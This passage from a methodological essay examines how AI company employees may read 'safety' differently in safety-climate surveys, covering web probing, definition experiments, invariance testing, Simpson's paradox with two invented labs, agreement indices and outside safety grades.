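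Coders can also disagree about what a respondent meant. In the Antwerp study, a second researcher independently repeated part of the coding, and the team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), so it is 0 when two coders agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.62 for judging whether answers matched the developers' intention and 0.66 for classifying the problems. If chance alone would produce 21 percent agreement, for example, a kappa of 0.62 would mean the coders agreed on 70 percent of answers. By a common convention, both values count as substantial agreement, but they leave many individual cases in dispute.

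Blair and Conrad report that the method's reliability is not especially high, whether researchers compare different samples, different coders of the same interviews or different teams testing the same questionnaire. They suspect that larger samples would reduce some of this inconsistency, because two small samples can each find real problems that the other missed. Larger samples would not resolve disagreements between coders who understand the categories differently.

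Disagreement between coders can be useful for safety items. Suppose an employee says that she thought about "the model refusing bad requests". One coder chooses content moderation and another chooses misuse prevention. Both may be right, because refusal training mixes the two and the employee may never have separated them. The interviewer should have asked which requests she meant. If the transcript doesn't settle it, the coders should record that they disagreed instead of forcing a decision. Coders from different backgrounds would also help, since an alignment researcher and a content moderator may each interpret a vague remark as being about their own subject.

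### Confidentiality and the choice of interviewer

The most informative probe, "What events came to mind?", is also the riskiest for employees to answer. An honest answer may involve an unreleased model, a security flaw or an argument with an executive. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may not know whether it allows her to discuss such things with an interviewer, so her safest course is to answer vaguely. Coders would then wrongly record "no specific meaning" for her.

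The company can reduce this problem by giving staff written permission to discuss such events with the interviewers, who would agree to keep technical details secret. That agreement should not let the company suppress findings about how staff read the survey items. Interviewers can also ask only what kind of event it was, which is usually enough to distinguish a faulty filter from an unfinished experiment without the employee having to name the model.

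Removing names does little to protect people in small teams. The cover sheet of the hospital interview guide has spaces for an identification number and a job title, but none for a name. A large hospital may have hundreds of nurses, so the title "nurse" doesn't identify anyone. In a five-person alignment team, a job title and one anecdote about a launch may be enough for a manager to guess who was speaking. Researchers can combine small teams in their reports and paraphrase anecdotes instead of quoting them. Combining teams can hide the differences the study was meant to find, so researchers could analyse teams separately and give the company only the combined results and the revised items.

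Recordings create a similar conflict. Cibelli Hibben and de Jong advise researchers to keep them so that others can trace each finding back to what respondents said. An employee who has criticised an executive may prefer not to be recorded. At the least, the consent form should state who will have access, as the same guidelines recommend, and say explicitly whether that includes the employer.

All this favours outside interviewers. Westat, AHRQ's contractor, conducted the hospital interviews by telephone, and its interviewers said they worked for a private research company. A nurse could therefore explain her answer to someone outside her hospital. Staff at an AI company would probably also speak more freely to an outsider, especially about launches that their managers approved.

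An interviewer who works at the company knows the jargon, already has access to confidential information and will notice when a colleague uses "launch" to mean an internal release. But colleagues may leave things unexplained because they assume she knows what they mean, and she may fill the gaps with her own reading of "safety". An outsider can ask what the word means without seeming to pretend not to know.

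Company staff could reasonably help write the intended readings and explain technical terms, while outsiders choose the participants, conduct the interviews and keep the transcripts. Managers who nominate interviewees may pick people who will say nothing awkward, so outsiders could instead draw names from each team's full staff list without telling managers whom they had selected.

The interviewer could also let employees keep their ticked answers private. She can learn that someone took "safety" to mean preventing misuse without knowing whether that person agreed with the item. This makes the interview less threatening, but she can't learn how employees handle the last step, choosing which answer to tick. The alignment researcher who ticked "Agree Slightly" against his own judgement would then seem to have understood the item and answered it sincerely.

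## Detecting different readings across a whole survey

To learn how many employees understand "safety" in each way, a company needs evidence from far more people than it can interview at length. It can ask respondents in writing what they meant, give some of them a definition and see whether their answers change, or look for signs of different readings in the scores.

### Asking about meaning inside the survey

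In web probing, an online survey includes the kind of follow-up question that an interviewer would ask. For example, an employee rates the item "Safety is not compromised to meet launch dates here". The next screen shows the item again with the question "What kind of safety were you thinking of when you answered?", and she types a few words in reply. Schuman described an earlier version in 1966, in which interviewers asked a random subsample of respondents how they had understood the questions.

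*Web probing* (Behr, Meitinger and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three types of probe. A specific probe, like the one above, asks which aspect of a term the respondent had in mind. A comprehension probe asks for a definition, and a category-selection probe asks why the respondent chose a particular answer. Specific probes are probably best for counting readings, because the replies are usually short and concern what people were thinking of when they answered. Category-selection probes, such as asking why someone ticked "Agree Slightly", produce short arguments, which take longer to sort but can reveal misunderstandings nobody had thought to look for.

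Typing answers is tiring, so a survey can include only a few probes per person. Behr and colleagues used up to eight or nine in a 15-minute survey and found this worked well. For long sets of items, they gave different probes to different groups of respondents. A company with a forty-item survey could give each employee probes on four items chosen at random. With 1,000 respondents, each item would get about 100 replies. If 20 of those 100 people mentioned misuse, the true share would probably be between 13 and 29 percent, a much narrower range than ten interviews can give.

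These estimates assume that people who skip a probe have the same readings as people who answer it. In two surveys with 30 probes, Behr and colleagues got no useful reply 9 percent of the time on average, but the rate can reach 30 percent when respondents know or care little about the topic. At an AI company, people who leave the box empty may often have had no specific kind of safety in mind, in which case the replies would make readings look more definite than they are.

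Probes could also affect the answers they are meant to explain. *The Effects of Open-Ended Probes on Closed Survey Questions in Web Surveys* (2023) reports that in most cases they had no such effect. But a safety survey repeats the word "safety" many times, and an employee who has just explained what she means by it may read it differently in later questions. A company can check this by giving a random group of staff no probes and comparing their scores with everyone else's.

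### A text box or a list of meanings

The survey can offer a list of meanings to tick instead of a text box. *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing* (Hadler, 2025) compared the two formats in an experiment with 2,184 people in Germany. Respondents rated their satisfaction with life, their satisfaction with their relationship, and their health. After each rating, they were asked which aspects they had considered. They were randomly assigned to answer in a text box or from a list.

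Between 20 and 35 percent of the replies in text boxes were empty or unusable, compared with 2 to 4 percent for the lists. Text boxes also took more work, because two people had to read the replies and independently assign them to themes. They agreed closely, with kappas between 0.78 and 1.00. Coders at an AI company would probably disagree more often, because themes such as content moderation and misuse prevention are probably harder to tell apart than "health" and "job".

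However, a list can suggest meanings. Respondents ticked an average of 2.3 to 2.5 aspects of their relationship, but typed only 1.5 or 1.6. The list may have saved them from typing things they had considered, or it may have reminded them of things they hadn't. The averages can't show which. Neuert, Meitinger and Behr's *Open-ended versus Closed Probes* also found that the two formats produced significantly different patterns of interpretation. A company that switched from text boxes to lists between two surveys could therefore mistake the effect of the new format for a change in how its staff understand safety.

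A safety list can also steer answers the way a leading probe does, because some options, such as "losing control of an AI system", sound more responsible than others.

Lists can leave meanings out, too. For each question, Hadler's coders found eight or nine themes that were missing from the list, each typed by at least 20 people. An "other" box helps only if people use it. For a safety survey, researchers could base the list on earlier interviews, show the options in random order, include "nothing in particular" and ask for the one meaning that mattered most. They could also give a random fifth of respondents a text box instead of the list. If hardly anyone in that group mentioned misalignment while a third of the others ticked it, the list would probably be inflating the figure.

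The timing of a probe also affects the replies. Hadler asked some people about their thoughts only after they had answered the other questions, including ten on unrelated topics. The delay raised the share of unusable text replies about life satisfaction from 20 to 25 percent, and the remaining replies drew more on topics from the questions in between. Similarly, an employee who is asked at the end of a survey what "safety" meant to her might describe a meaning she picked up from a later question.

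### Web probes compared with interviews

*Comparing Cognitive Interviewing and Online Probing* (Meitinger and Behr, 2016) found signs of better replies in interviews, but web probing could make up for this with a larger sample. *Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing* (Lenzner and Neuert, 2017) repeated the comparison with four German items on citizenship and national identity, using 508 web respondents and 20 interviewees. The table shows how common some of the problems were.

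| Problem | Interviews | Web probes |
|---|---|---|
| Thought of all sorts of elections when the item was about national ones | 55% | 53% |
| Did not think of national elections, and would have answered differently if they had | 15% | 23% |
| Associated "civil disobedience" with violence | 15% | 12% |
| Found the term "civil disobedience" unfamiliar or undefined | 30% | 5% |

The two methods found most of these misreadings at similar rates, but differed widely in how often they found that respondents didn't know a term. Lenzner and Neuert suggest that interviewees often remarked on an unfamiliar term before the interviewer had asked anything, while web respondents concentrated on answering the probe. This difference matters less for "safety", because people at AI companies generally believe they understand the word.

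Both methods led to the same revisions of all four items. This agreement is slightly less convincing because the same two researchers analysed both sets of replies, and what they saw in one may have influenced what they saw in the other. About 14 percent of the web replies were missing or unusable, and some respondents had copied definitions from the internet. Employees of an AI company could get definitions even more easily by asking a chatbot.

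In three of the four items, misreadings shifted answers in a particular direction. People who were thinking mainly of local elections gave more importance to foreign residents' right to vote. People who misunderstood "citizen of the world", for example as simply an inhabitant of the world, were more likely to agree that they felt like one. A company could look for the same pattern by comparing the average ratings of employees with different readings of "safety".

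A gap between those averages wouldn't prove that the different readings caused it. An employee may think of misalignment when she reads "safety" because she already believes the company is reckless about it, and she might give the company a low mark on every other kind of safety too. To find out whether the meaning of the word changes the answer, researchers have to change only the meaning.

### Giving half the respondents a definition

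A definition experiment splits the staff at random into two halves. One half rates the launch-date item as it stands. The other half first reads that "safety" here means preventing large-scale harm from AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Both halves should contain roughly the same mix of jobs and opinions, so if their scores differ by more than chance can explain, the definition must be the cause. The researchers who redefined AI safety between their 2016 and 2019 surveys could have used this design to separate the effect of the new wording from a real change in opinion.

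Definitions can change answers even to questions about everyday facts. Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today's and Tomorrow's Surveys* describes a study by Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad in which 125 New Yorkers answered a US government smoking survey by telephone. They then completed a questionnaire about how they had understood its terms, and answered the original questions again, this time with official definitions.

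*When Do Misunderstandings Matter?* reports on 131 interviews about tobacco use. Respondents' understanding differed from the official definition in at least one way 59 percent of the time, and in 45 percent of those cases they changed their answer after reading the definition. When asked "Have you smoked at least 100 cigarettes in your entire life?", some people counted cigars or marijuana, and others left out cigarettes they hadn't bought themselves. These different interpretations misclassified 10 percent of respondents as smokers or nonsmokers, and 12 percent changed their answer to this question.

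Many misunderstandings therefore did not change people's answers. Someone who has smoked a packet a day for thirty years will say yes whether or not cigars count. Similarly, an employee who thinks her company is careful about everything will give the same answer whichever kind of safety she has in mind.

Schober and Conrad showed in a 1997 laboratory experiment, which Conrad summarises in *Conversational Interviewing*, that definitions matter most in unclear cases. In telephone interviews, professional interviewers asked questions from three big government surveys. Each respondent answered from an invented description of someone's circumstances, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Some interviewers could explain what words meant, while others had to leave that to the respondent. When the description clearly fitted the question, accuracy was almost perfect either way. When the fit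 was less clear, for example when a question was about furniture and the purchase was a floor lamp, explanations increased accuracy by almost 60 percent. They also tripled the length of the interviews.

In a later experiment of the same kind, respondents answered only 28 percent of the unclear cases correctly without explanations. They answered 87 percent correctly when interviewers could explain terms in their own words, whether or not respondents had asked. Respondents asked for help in fewer than half of the unclear cases. In an online version, they clicked for definitions in 83 percent of such cases if the instructions had told them to make sure they understood correctly, but in only 23 percent if they just knew that definitions were available. A definition experiment should show the definition to everyone in the relevant group, because most people wouldn't click on a link.

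Safety items have no correct answers to check responses against, but a company could borrow the idea of fictional cases. It could describe ten incidents, such as a leak of conversation titles or a model that behaves differently under test, and ask staff which ones they would call safety problems. The replies would show what each person counts as safety without requiring them to define the word.

### What a change in the score shows

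If the half with the definition gives lower scores, at least some people would have answered differently without it. The size of the drop doesn't show how many, because it equals the share of people affected multiplied by how far their answers move on average. A drop of 0.2 points could mean that 40 percent of staff gave scores half a point lower, or that 20 percent gave scores a full point lower.

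A lower score after a definition is added also doesn't prove that people had a different reading before. A definition that mentions large-scale harm may remind an employee of a danger they had always counted as safety but had forgotten that day. It may also hint at the answer the company wants. Conrad and Schober write that people's interpretations of terms vary at least as much in questions about attitudes as in questions about facts, but that it is unclear whether such terms can be explained without biasing the attitudes people report. A large company could test five versions of the item, one without a definition and one for each of the four readings. If only the misalignment definition lowered the score, the drop could hardly be due to a general tendency to become more critical after reading any definition.

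An unchanged score is even harder to interpret. Suppose 200 employees read the definition. Thirty who would have agreed, with filters in mind, now disagree, and thirty who would have disagreed because of a recent outage now agree. The share who agree stays the same, although the definition has changed 60 answers, or 30 percent. The score would also stay the same if people skipped the definition, or if the company deserved equal marks for every kind of safety.

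A small experiment can also miss a real change. With 200 people in each half and about 70 percent agreeing, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

Asking the same people twice reveals changes that cancel out in the average, but people also change their answers for no particular reason. Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, asked a national US sample ten questions about housing and purchases, and a second interviewer repeated the questions a week later. For half of the 227 respondents, the second interviewer could explain what the questions meant. These respondents changed 22 percent of their answers, while the others, who got no explanations, changed 11 percent, so about half of the changes in the first group would probably have happened anyway. A company that asked staff to rate the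 launch-date item a second time, with a definition, would need a similar comparison group who saw the original wording twice.

### Looking for different readings in the scores

Analysts can also search for different readings in answers that a company has already collected. They test for measurement invariance, the property that people with the same standing on the thing measured give the same answers whichever group they belong to. The basic model for one item is:

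answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

For the launch-date item, the trait is how strongly an employee believes that the company puts safety first. Analysts estimate it from her answers to all the items and can set the company average at zero. The intercept is then the answer they expect from an employee whose trait is average. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, and the error covers everything else, such as a misclick.

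Suppose the intercept is 3.5 on the five-point scale and the loading is 0.8. An engineer whose trait is 1 should answer about 3.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.3. If the intercept for alignment researchers is 2.7, a researcher with the same trait should answer about 3.5, so the item makes researchers look more critical than they are. If the loading for researchers were 0.1, their answers would depend very little on their opinion of the company.

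Analysts usually test for invariance in steps. They check whether the same items belong together in each group, then whether the loadings are equal across groups, then the intercepts, and sometimes the error variances. Meitinger, Davidov and colleagues (2020) explain that comparing average scores requires equal intercepts, and that this level of invariance is often hard to reach.

A related method tests for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from different groups answer an item differently despite having the same level of the trait being measured. For example, among people who average 4 on the other items, an analyst might find that 80 percent of the engineers but only 40 percent of the alignment researchers agree with the launch-date item.

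Several causes could produce such a result. The researchers may have read "safety" as avoiding catastrophic misalignment, or "launch" as the start of internal use. Or they may have understood the item as the engineers did but seen a launch the engineers never heard about. In that case the item has measured a real difference in what the two groups saw, and rewriting it would be a mistake.

Katharina Meitinger's *Necessary but Insufficient* (2017) shows how web probes can supply the missing explanation. Earlier tests of survey items on patriotism and nationalism had failed to establish equal intercepts across countries. Meitinger combined new tests with web probes. According to Behr and colleagues, the tests pointed to an item about social security benefits, and the probes revealed that many Mexican respondents took it to be about crime and security in their country. Ercikan and Pellegrino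 describe similar work on educational tests, where researchers have studied response processes to learn whether language or teaching methods make an item harder for one group.

### Why a survey can pass

A survey can pass all these tests even when two groups read "safety" differently in every item. Suppose engineers read it as product reliability and alignment researchers read it as preventing catastrophic misalignment. Everyone in both groups agrees that the company deserves a 1 for reliability and a −1 for preventing misalignment. If each item has the same intercept and loading in both groups, the engineers answer about 4.3 on the launch-date item and the researchers about 2.7. On another item, with an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.5, they answer about 3.5 and 2.5.

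On each item, the gap between the groups is twice the loading. The same gaps would appear if both groups meant the same kind of safety and the researchers had a lower opinion of the company. The tests don't detect the different readings, because the equation doesn't specify what the trait is about. An analyst would report that the two groups sharply disagree, although they differ only in what they mean by "safety".

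Suppose the company adds one item that defines safety as preventing catastrophic misalignment. Both groups give it the same low answer. The engineers' other answers suggest a high opinion of the company, so their low answer looks odd, and the tests flag the new item. If the analyst deletes it to improve the statistics, the survey loses the only item that both groups understood in the same way.

The tests also compare only the groups an analyst chooses. If half of the engineers and half of the researchers think of filters when they read "safety", comparing the two teams may not reveal the different readings. Analysts could instead group people by their replies to a web probe, but each group must be large enough, so the tests can't be used on a team of five.

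Whether a survey passes an invariance test can also depend on the criterion. *Development and Psychometric Validation of the Chinese Online Disinhibition Scale for Adolescents* compared boys and girls in a sample of 687. A chi-square test, which becomes more sensitive as samples grow, showed a significant difference when the researchers required equal intercepts. Two other measures of fit stayed within the usual limits, so the researchers concluded that the scale worked equally well for both groups. That may have been reasonable, but if a company reports only that its survey "showed invariance", readers can't tell whether it made a similar decision.

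### Language models as interviewers and coders

In web probing, nobody can follow up on a vague reply. If an employee types "bad requests", a language model could immediately ask which requests she means. Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses its model Claude to conduct interviews of 10 to 15 minutes. Human researchers review the interview plan beforehand and analyse the transcripts with the model afterwards. In its first test, the tool interviewed 1,250 professionals about how they use AI at work, including 125 scientists and 125 people in creative jobs.

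This makes it practical to interview everyone at a company instead of twenty people. But the test was about the use of AI, so it can't show whether Claude notices misreadings of survey items as well as a trained interviewer does. Researchers could find out by having both interview people about deliberately damaged questions, as Blair and Conrad did with human interviewers. They should also check the model's probes for leading questions such as "Do you mean losing control?", because a model that tends to ask them could affect every interview, rather than only those done by one interviewer.

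Interviewing more people doesn't make their self-reports more accurate. In Anthropic's test, 65 percent of participants described their use of AI mainly as collaboration and 35 percent as automation. The company's earlier analysis of conversations with Claude found 47 percent collaboration and 49 percent automation. Anthropic lists several possible reasons for the difference, including differences between the two groups of users and inaccurate self-reports.

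A model could also sort thousands of typed replies into readings. Human coders would need to sort a random sample so that researchers could calculate how closely the model's codes match theirs, especially on hard cases such as "refusing bad requests". A developer's model may have learned the developer's vocabulary, which could lead it to put ambiguous replies in the category the company prefers. A simple check would be to compare its codes with those from another company's model.

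Simulated respondents are useful for a narrower purpose. A model playing a product engineer can suggest misreadings of a draft item within seconds, and researchers can then look for them among real staff. But if 30 of 100 simulated engineers mention outages, that share reflects the model and its instructions, not how common the reading is at the company. The model also lacks information about recent events at the company, such as a disputed launch, that may affect how real engineers read the item.

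Confidentiality is the biggest obstacle when an AI company's own model questions its staff. The participants in Anthropic's test agreed to let the company publish their transcripts. An employee who explains which launch made her tick "Disagree Strongly" could hardly agree to publication, and she may doubt that a conversation on her employer's systems will be kept from her managers. She might also be worried about the model that is asking the questions.

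Using a competitor's model would protect an employee from her managers but could reveal the company's secrets to the competitor. Outside researchers could run a publicly available model on their own computers, under the same written permission and confidentiality agreement as human interviewers. For a five-person alignment team, whose members are easy to recognise from what they say, a short list of meanings to tick may still be safer, despite the risk of suggesting meanings they didn't have in mind.

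## How different readings distort comparisons

Sexton and colleagues describe hospitals that use safety climate scores to compare units with each other and with their own earlier results. If AI companies used scores this way, a company could rank below a more careless rival, or appear to be getting worse, only because the mix of meanings its staff gave to "safety" differed from the rival's or had changed since the earlier survey.

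### Two labs, four readings

A group's average score depends on how many people have each reading and on the marks those people give:

average = sum over all readings of (share of staff with the reading × their average score)

The table shows two invented labs. Staff rated the item "Safety is not compromised to meet launch dates here" from 1 to 5, then told researchers which kind of safety they had in mind.

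| Reading | Share at Lab A | Score at Lab A | Share at Lab B | Score at Lab B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content moderation | 0.50 | 4.2 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| Product reliability | 0.30 | 4.0 | 0.10 | 4.2 |
| Misuse prevention | 0.15 | 3.4 | 0.30 | 3.6 |
| Catastrophic misalignment | 0.05 | 2.6 | 0.50 | 2.8 |

Lab A's average is 0.50 × 4.2 + 0.30 × 4.0 + 0.15 × 3.4 + 0.05 × 2.6 = 3.94. The same calculation for Lab B gives 3.34. Lab B's average is 0.60 points lower even though it scores higher on every reading, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. It happens because half of Lab B's staff judged their company on misalignment, where both labs score lowest, while half of Lab A's staff judged theirs on content moderation, where both score highest.

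An analyst can split the gap between the labs into two parts. The composition effect comes from the different mixes of readings, and the within-reading effect comes from different scores under the same reading:

composition effect = sum of (A's share − B's share) × mean of the two labs' scores

within-reading effect = sum of (A's score − B's score) × mean of the two labs' shares

The composition effect is 0.40 × 4.3 + 0.20 × 4.1 − 0.15 × 3.5 − 0.45 × 2.7 = +0.80. Lab A scores 0.2 lower on every reading, so the within-reading effect is −0.20. The two effects add up to the gap of 0.60.

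Averaging the two labs' values treats the labs equally and leaves no remainder. An analyst could instead use Lab A's scores and Lab B's shares, or the reverse, and would get the same result in this example because Lab B's lead is 0.2 on every reading. If its lead were large on misuse and small on moderation, the choice of weights would change the size of both effects.

The same method works for percentages. Hospitals often compare the share of staff who agree slightly or strongly with an item, and that share is also an average.

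Different readings of "safety" also distort comparisons between teams within a company, and the mix of readings may differ even more between teams than between companies. Sexton and colleagues found more variation between clinical areas than within them. They also report that airline attitudes generally vary more between departments and fleets than between whole companies. In a hospital, such a pattern suggests that each unit has its own climate, but at an AI company it could also arise because departments are organized by job role and people in different roles may read "safety" differently.

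### Changes from one year to the next

Suppose a fifth of Lab A's staff switch from the content moderation reading to the catastrophic misalignment reading between two annual surveys, and the score for each reading stays the same. The average falls by 0.20 × (4.2 − 2.6) = 0.32, from 3.94 to 3.62. A board that saw only the averages might think the company had become more careless.

Staff might switch readings because of an alarming incident at another company, a talk by an alignment researcher or a change in official vocabulary. The switch could also hide real progress. If Lab A improved by 0.3 points on every reading in the same year, its average would still fall slightly, to 3.92.

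Departures can have the opposite effect. If half of the people at Lab B who read "safety" as preventing misalignment resigned, and nobody replaced them, the lab's average would rise from 3.34 to 3.52. The lab could report a better safety climate after losing many of the people who worried most about catastrophe.

### Agreement between people who mean different things

An average describes a group's climate only if the group's members broadly agree, so researchers often calculate an index of agreement first. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, compares several. One common index is r_wg:

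r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance of random answering)

The variance measures how widely answers spread around their average. *Context matters*, a study of climate in organisations, gives the variance of random answers, with every option equally likely, as (A² − 1)/12, where A is the number of options. For five options this is 24/12 = 2. The index is 1 if everyone ticks the same box and 0 if the answers are as scattered as random ones. By convention, 0.70 or more counts as good agreement.

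Suppose answers from people who share a reading have a variance of 0.4 at both labs. Differences between readings add 0.17 at Lab A and 0.35 at Lab B, for totals of 0.57 and 0.75. The index is therefore 1 − 0.57/2 = 0.72 at Lab A and 1 − 0.75/2 = 0.62 at Lab B.

Lab A passes and Lab B fails, although Lab A's staff agree no more than Lab B's about what "safety" means. At each lab, two employees picked at random have about a 36 percent chance of sharing a reading. Lab A passes because four-fifths of its staff think of either moderation or reliability, and the scores for those two readings differ by only 0.2.

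The result also depends on how we assume random answers are distributed. Because of acquiescence bias, careless answers may lean towards agreement. Suppose that 5, 15, 20, 35 and 25 percent of careless respondents would tick the five options, from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement. The variance of random answering would then be 1.34, and Lab A's index would drop to 0.58. *Developing measures to assess constructs from the Inner Setting domain*, a study of clinics, shows how large this effect can be in real data. When the researchers assumed that every option was equally likely, all seven scales passed, with values from 0.73 to 0.91. When they assumed a slightly skewed distribution, the values ranged from 0.53 to 0.76, and two scales fell below 0.70.

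The usual version of the index for multi-item scales also rises with the number of items, even if people agree no more on each one. If Lab B's staff answered ten items with the same spread as the launch-date item, this version would give 0.94, and the lab would pass easily. For comparison, *Instrument for stress-related job analysis for hospital physicians* reports averages of roughly 0.60 to 0.80 on most scales across 52 hospital departments. *Context matters* recommends a variant that does not rise with the number of items. With that variant, Lab B would stay at 0.62, but Lab A would still pass.

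### Why the split does not prove a cause

The composition effect measures how much of a gap is associated with the different mixes of readings, but not whether the readings caused it. Two very different explanations fit the labs' figures equally well. One is that an employee's reading of "safety" determines the mark they give, so a typical employee of Lab A would give 4.2 if the item named content moderation and 2.6 if it named catastrophic misalignment. If both labs defined "safety" as preventing catastrophic misalignment, Lab A's average would then fall to 2.6 and Lab B's to 2.8, putting Lab B ahead.

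The other explanation is that each employee has a fixed opinion of the company and would give it the same mark for any kind of safety, and the critics happen to think of misalignment when they see the word "safety." The definition would then change nobody's answer, and Lab A would stay ahead by 0.60. The formula gives a composition effect of 0.80 under both explanations.

A definition experiment at each lab would help to separate these explanations. Each is probably partly right, and the balance may differ by job. A product engineer might give a much lower rating when an item names misalignment. An alignment researcher asked about content filters might not know how good they are and answer from her general view of the company.

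Even if fixed opinions explained the whole gap, Lab A wouldn't necessarily be safer. It might have fewer critics because it hired fewer people to look for the most serious dangers.

### Different standards

Two employees can mean the same thing by "safety" and see the same events, yet give different ratings because they compare the company with different things. A week of testing before a launch may seem reckless to someone who came from a nuclear power station and very careful to someone who came from a start-up that released software every day.

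*What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (Heine, Lehman and colleagues, 2002) calls this the reference-group effect and illustrates it with height. A man of 5 feet 9 inches may feel tall in a country where men average 5 feet 8, while a man of 5 feet 11 may feel short in a country where they average 6 feet. If both rated their height from "short" to "tall", the shorter man would get the higher score.

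Many scholars believe that people in East Asia are more concerned with their group, and people in North America with their independence, but questionnaires often fail to show this. Heine and colleagues found 76 published comparisons, of which 42 went in the expected direction and 34 went the other way, when chance alone would give 38 each way.

They then tested whether different standards could be the reason. Sixty-eight Japanese exchange students in Canada and 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan filled in three versions of the same questionnaire. One used the standard wording, one asked them to compare themselves with most Japanese people, and one asked them to compare themselves with most North Americans. The standard wording gave only weak signs of the expected difference, but the difference was clear when people compared themselves with members of the other culture. It reversed when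 they compared themselves with their compatriots, perhaps because people who have lived abroad have become a little unlike those at home.

Participants might have been repeating stereotypes, so Heine and colleagues also analysed questionnaires that mentioned no comparison group. The expected differences appeared between Canadians of European and Asian descent, and between Japanese people who had and had not spent time in the West. They did not appear consistently between Canada and Japan as a whole, although the two countries should differ more than groups within either one. Heine and colleagues argue that people in the same country judge themselves against a shared standard, so real differences between them show up in their answers.

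Later researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* supports the concern. It found that behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness in each country matched people's perceptions of national character but not the average of how people rated themselves. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* suggests the problem is less serious. It examined how people in many countries rated their own social and economic position, and found that people in richer countries rated themselves higher. If people compared themselves only with their compatriots, average ratings should be unrelated to national wealth.

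The evidence about wealth may not carry over to AI companies. Most people have some idea whether their country is rich or poor, but an employee of one lab may know little about how another makes launch decisions. All of this research also concerned how people describe themselves, while employees answering a safety item describe their employer. The evidence is still a good reason to doubt small differences between labs. Lab B's lead of 0.2 on every reading could mean that its staff expect less, and splitting the gap by reading would not reveal this. One way to check is to have everyone rate anchoring vignettes, which are short fictional cases, on the same scale.

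Standards may differ less within a company. Heine and colleagues suggest this could explain why a survey of IBM employees in 40 countries found consistent differences between countries, since the employees may all have had IBM's style of management in mind. But an AI company that hires from social media firms, universities and the military may start with several standards.

### A general opinion of management

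Some employees may answer safety items mainly from their overall opinion of management. Reviews of safety climate questionnaires suggest that this is common. Researchers often use factor analysis, which groups items people tend to answer alike, and about three-quarters of the studies found a group of items about management. One interpretation is that the questionnaires largely measure employees' general opinion of management and little of the deeper assumptions that make up a safety culture.

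A plausible reason is that a policy that sounds simple to executives reaches staff as many procedures, tools and deadlines. These differ from job to job, but employees across the organisation often share an impression of its leaders. A survey question meant for everyone may therefore measure that impression more than anything specific about safety.

Gratitude toward an employer can also distort comparisons, even when employees read "safety" the same way. Suppose Lab A lets its staff sell shares at a high price just before the survey, and their gratitude raises every answer by 0.3 points, whichever of the four readings they use. Splitting the change by reading would count this as a within-reading improvement, although no launch decision had changed.

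To check whether a safety item mostly reflects employees' general opinion of management, a company could include a few items about management that are unrelated to safety, such as whether leaders explain pay decisions clearly. If answers to these items predict answers to the safety item as well as the other safety items do, the safety item probably measures little beyond that general opinion. A strong correlation wouldn't prove this, though, because good managers may both explain pay clearly and delay unsafe launches.

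The hospital questionnaire has separate scales for safety climate, perceptions of management and job satisfaction, among others. Somewhat encouragingly, Sexton and colleagues found that these scales were less closely related across clinical areas than across individuals. Perhaps personal gratitude and resentment partly cancel out in a unit's average, although resentment shared by the whole unit, such as over a pay cut, would not.

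A general opinion of management can still be useful evidence. Executives decide when to launch a model, so a board should want to know if most of the staff distrust them. But the board shouldn't report that distrust as a finding about misuse prevention or misalignment.

### Outside grades for different kinds of safety

The two invented labs swap ranks because their scores differ so much between readings. No published staff scores show whether this happens at real companies, but the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, graded by outside reviewers rather than employees, gives a rough idea of how much a company's marks depend on the kind of safety being graded.

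| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
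| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

No two companies switch order between the grades for current harms and those for existential safety, but there are many ties. Anthropic got a higher grade than OpenAI on current harms and tied with it on existential safety. OpenAI tied with Google DeepMind on current harms and got a higher grade on existential safety. Six companies got an F for existential safety, so those grades can't be used to rank them against each other.

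The order does change in other domains. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud rank above Meta on current harms but below it on risk assessment, which covers how companies test their models for dangerous abilities.

In the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 index, OpenAI got the highest grade for current harms but scored below Anthropic and Google DeepMind on existential safety. OpenAI got a B for current harms and an F for existential safety, Anthropic got a B- and a D, and Google DeepMind got a C+ and a D-.

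OpenAI's grade for current harms fell from B to C between the two indexes, but the domain had changed. By 2026 it also covered major safety incidents and military use, and it no longer included two tests of how well models resist attacks. Some of the reviewers had changed too. This makes it hard to tell how much of the drop reflects a change in the company. Staff surveys have the same problem when respondents change what they take "safety" to mean.

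Different readings of "safety" could rank Anthropic below OpenAI even though its grades are at least as high for both current harms and existential safety. The index converts letters into numbers, so Anthropic's B- for current harms becomes 2.7, its D+ for existential safety becomes 1.3, and OpenAI's C for current harms becomes 2.0. If staff gave their own companies exactly these marks and everyone at OpenAI thought of current harms, Anthropic would have the lower average whenever more than half of its staff thought of existential safety.

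Employees might give very different grades from the Future of Life Institute's seven reviewers, because employees can see unpublished tests and arguments over launches, while the reviewers relied mainly on public documents. The institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue safety culture. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so differences between domains' grades may partly depend on who graded them.

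### Comparisons that survive

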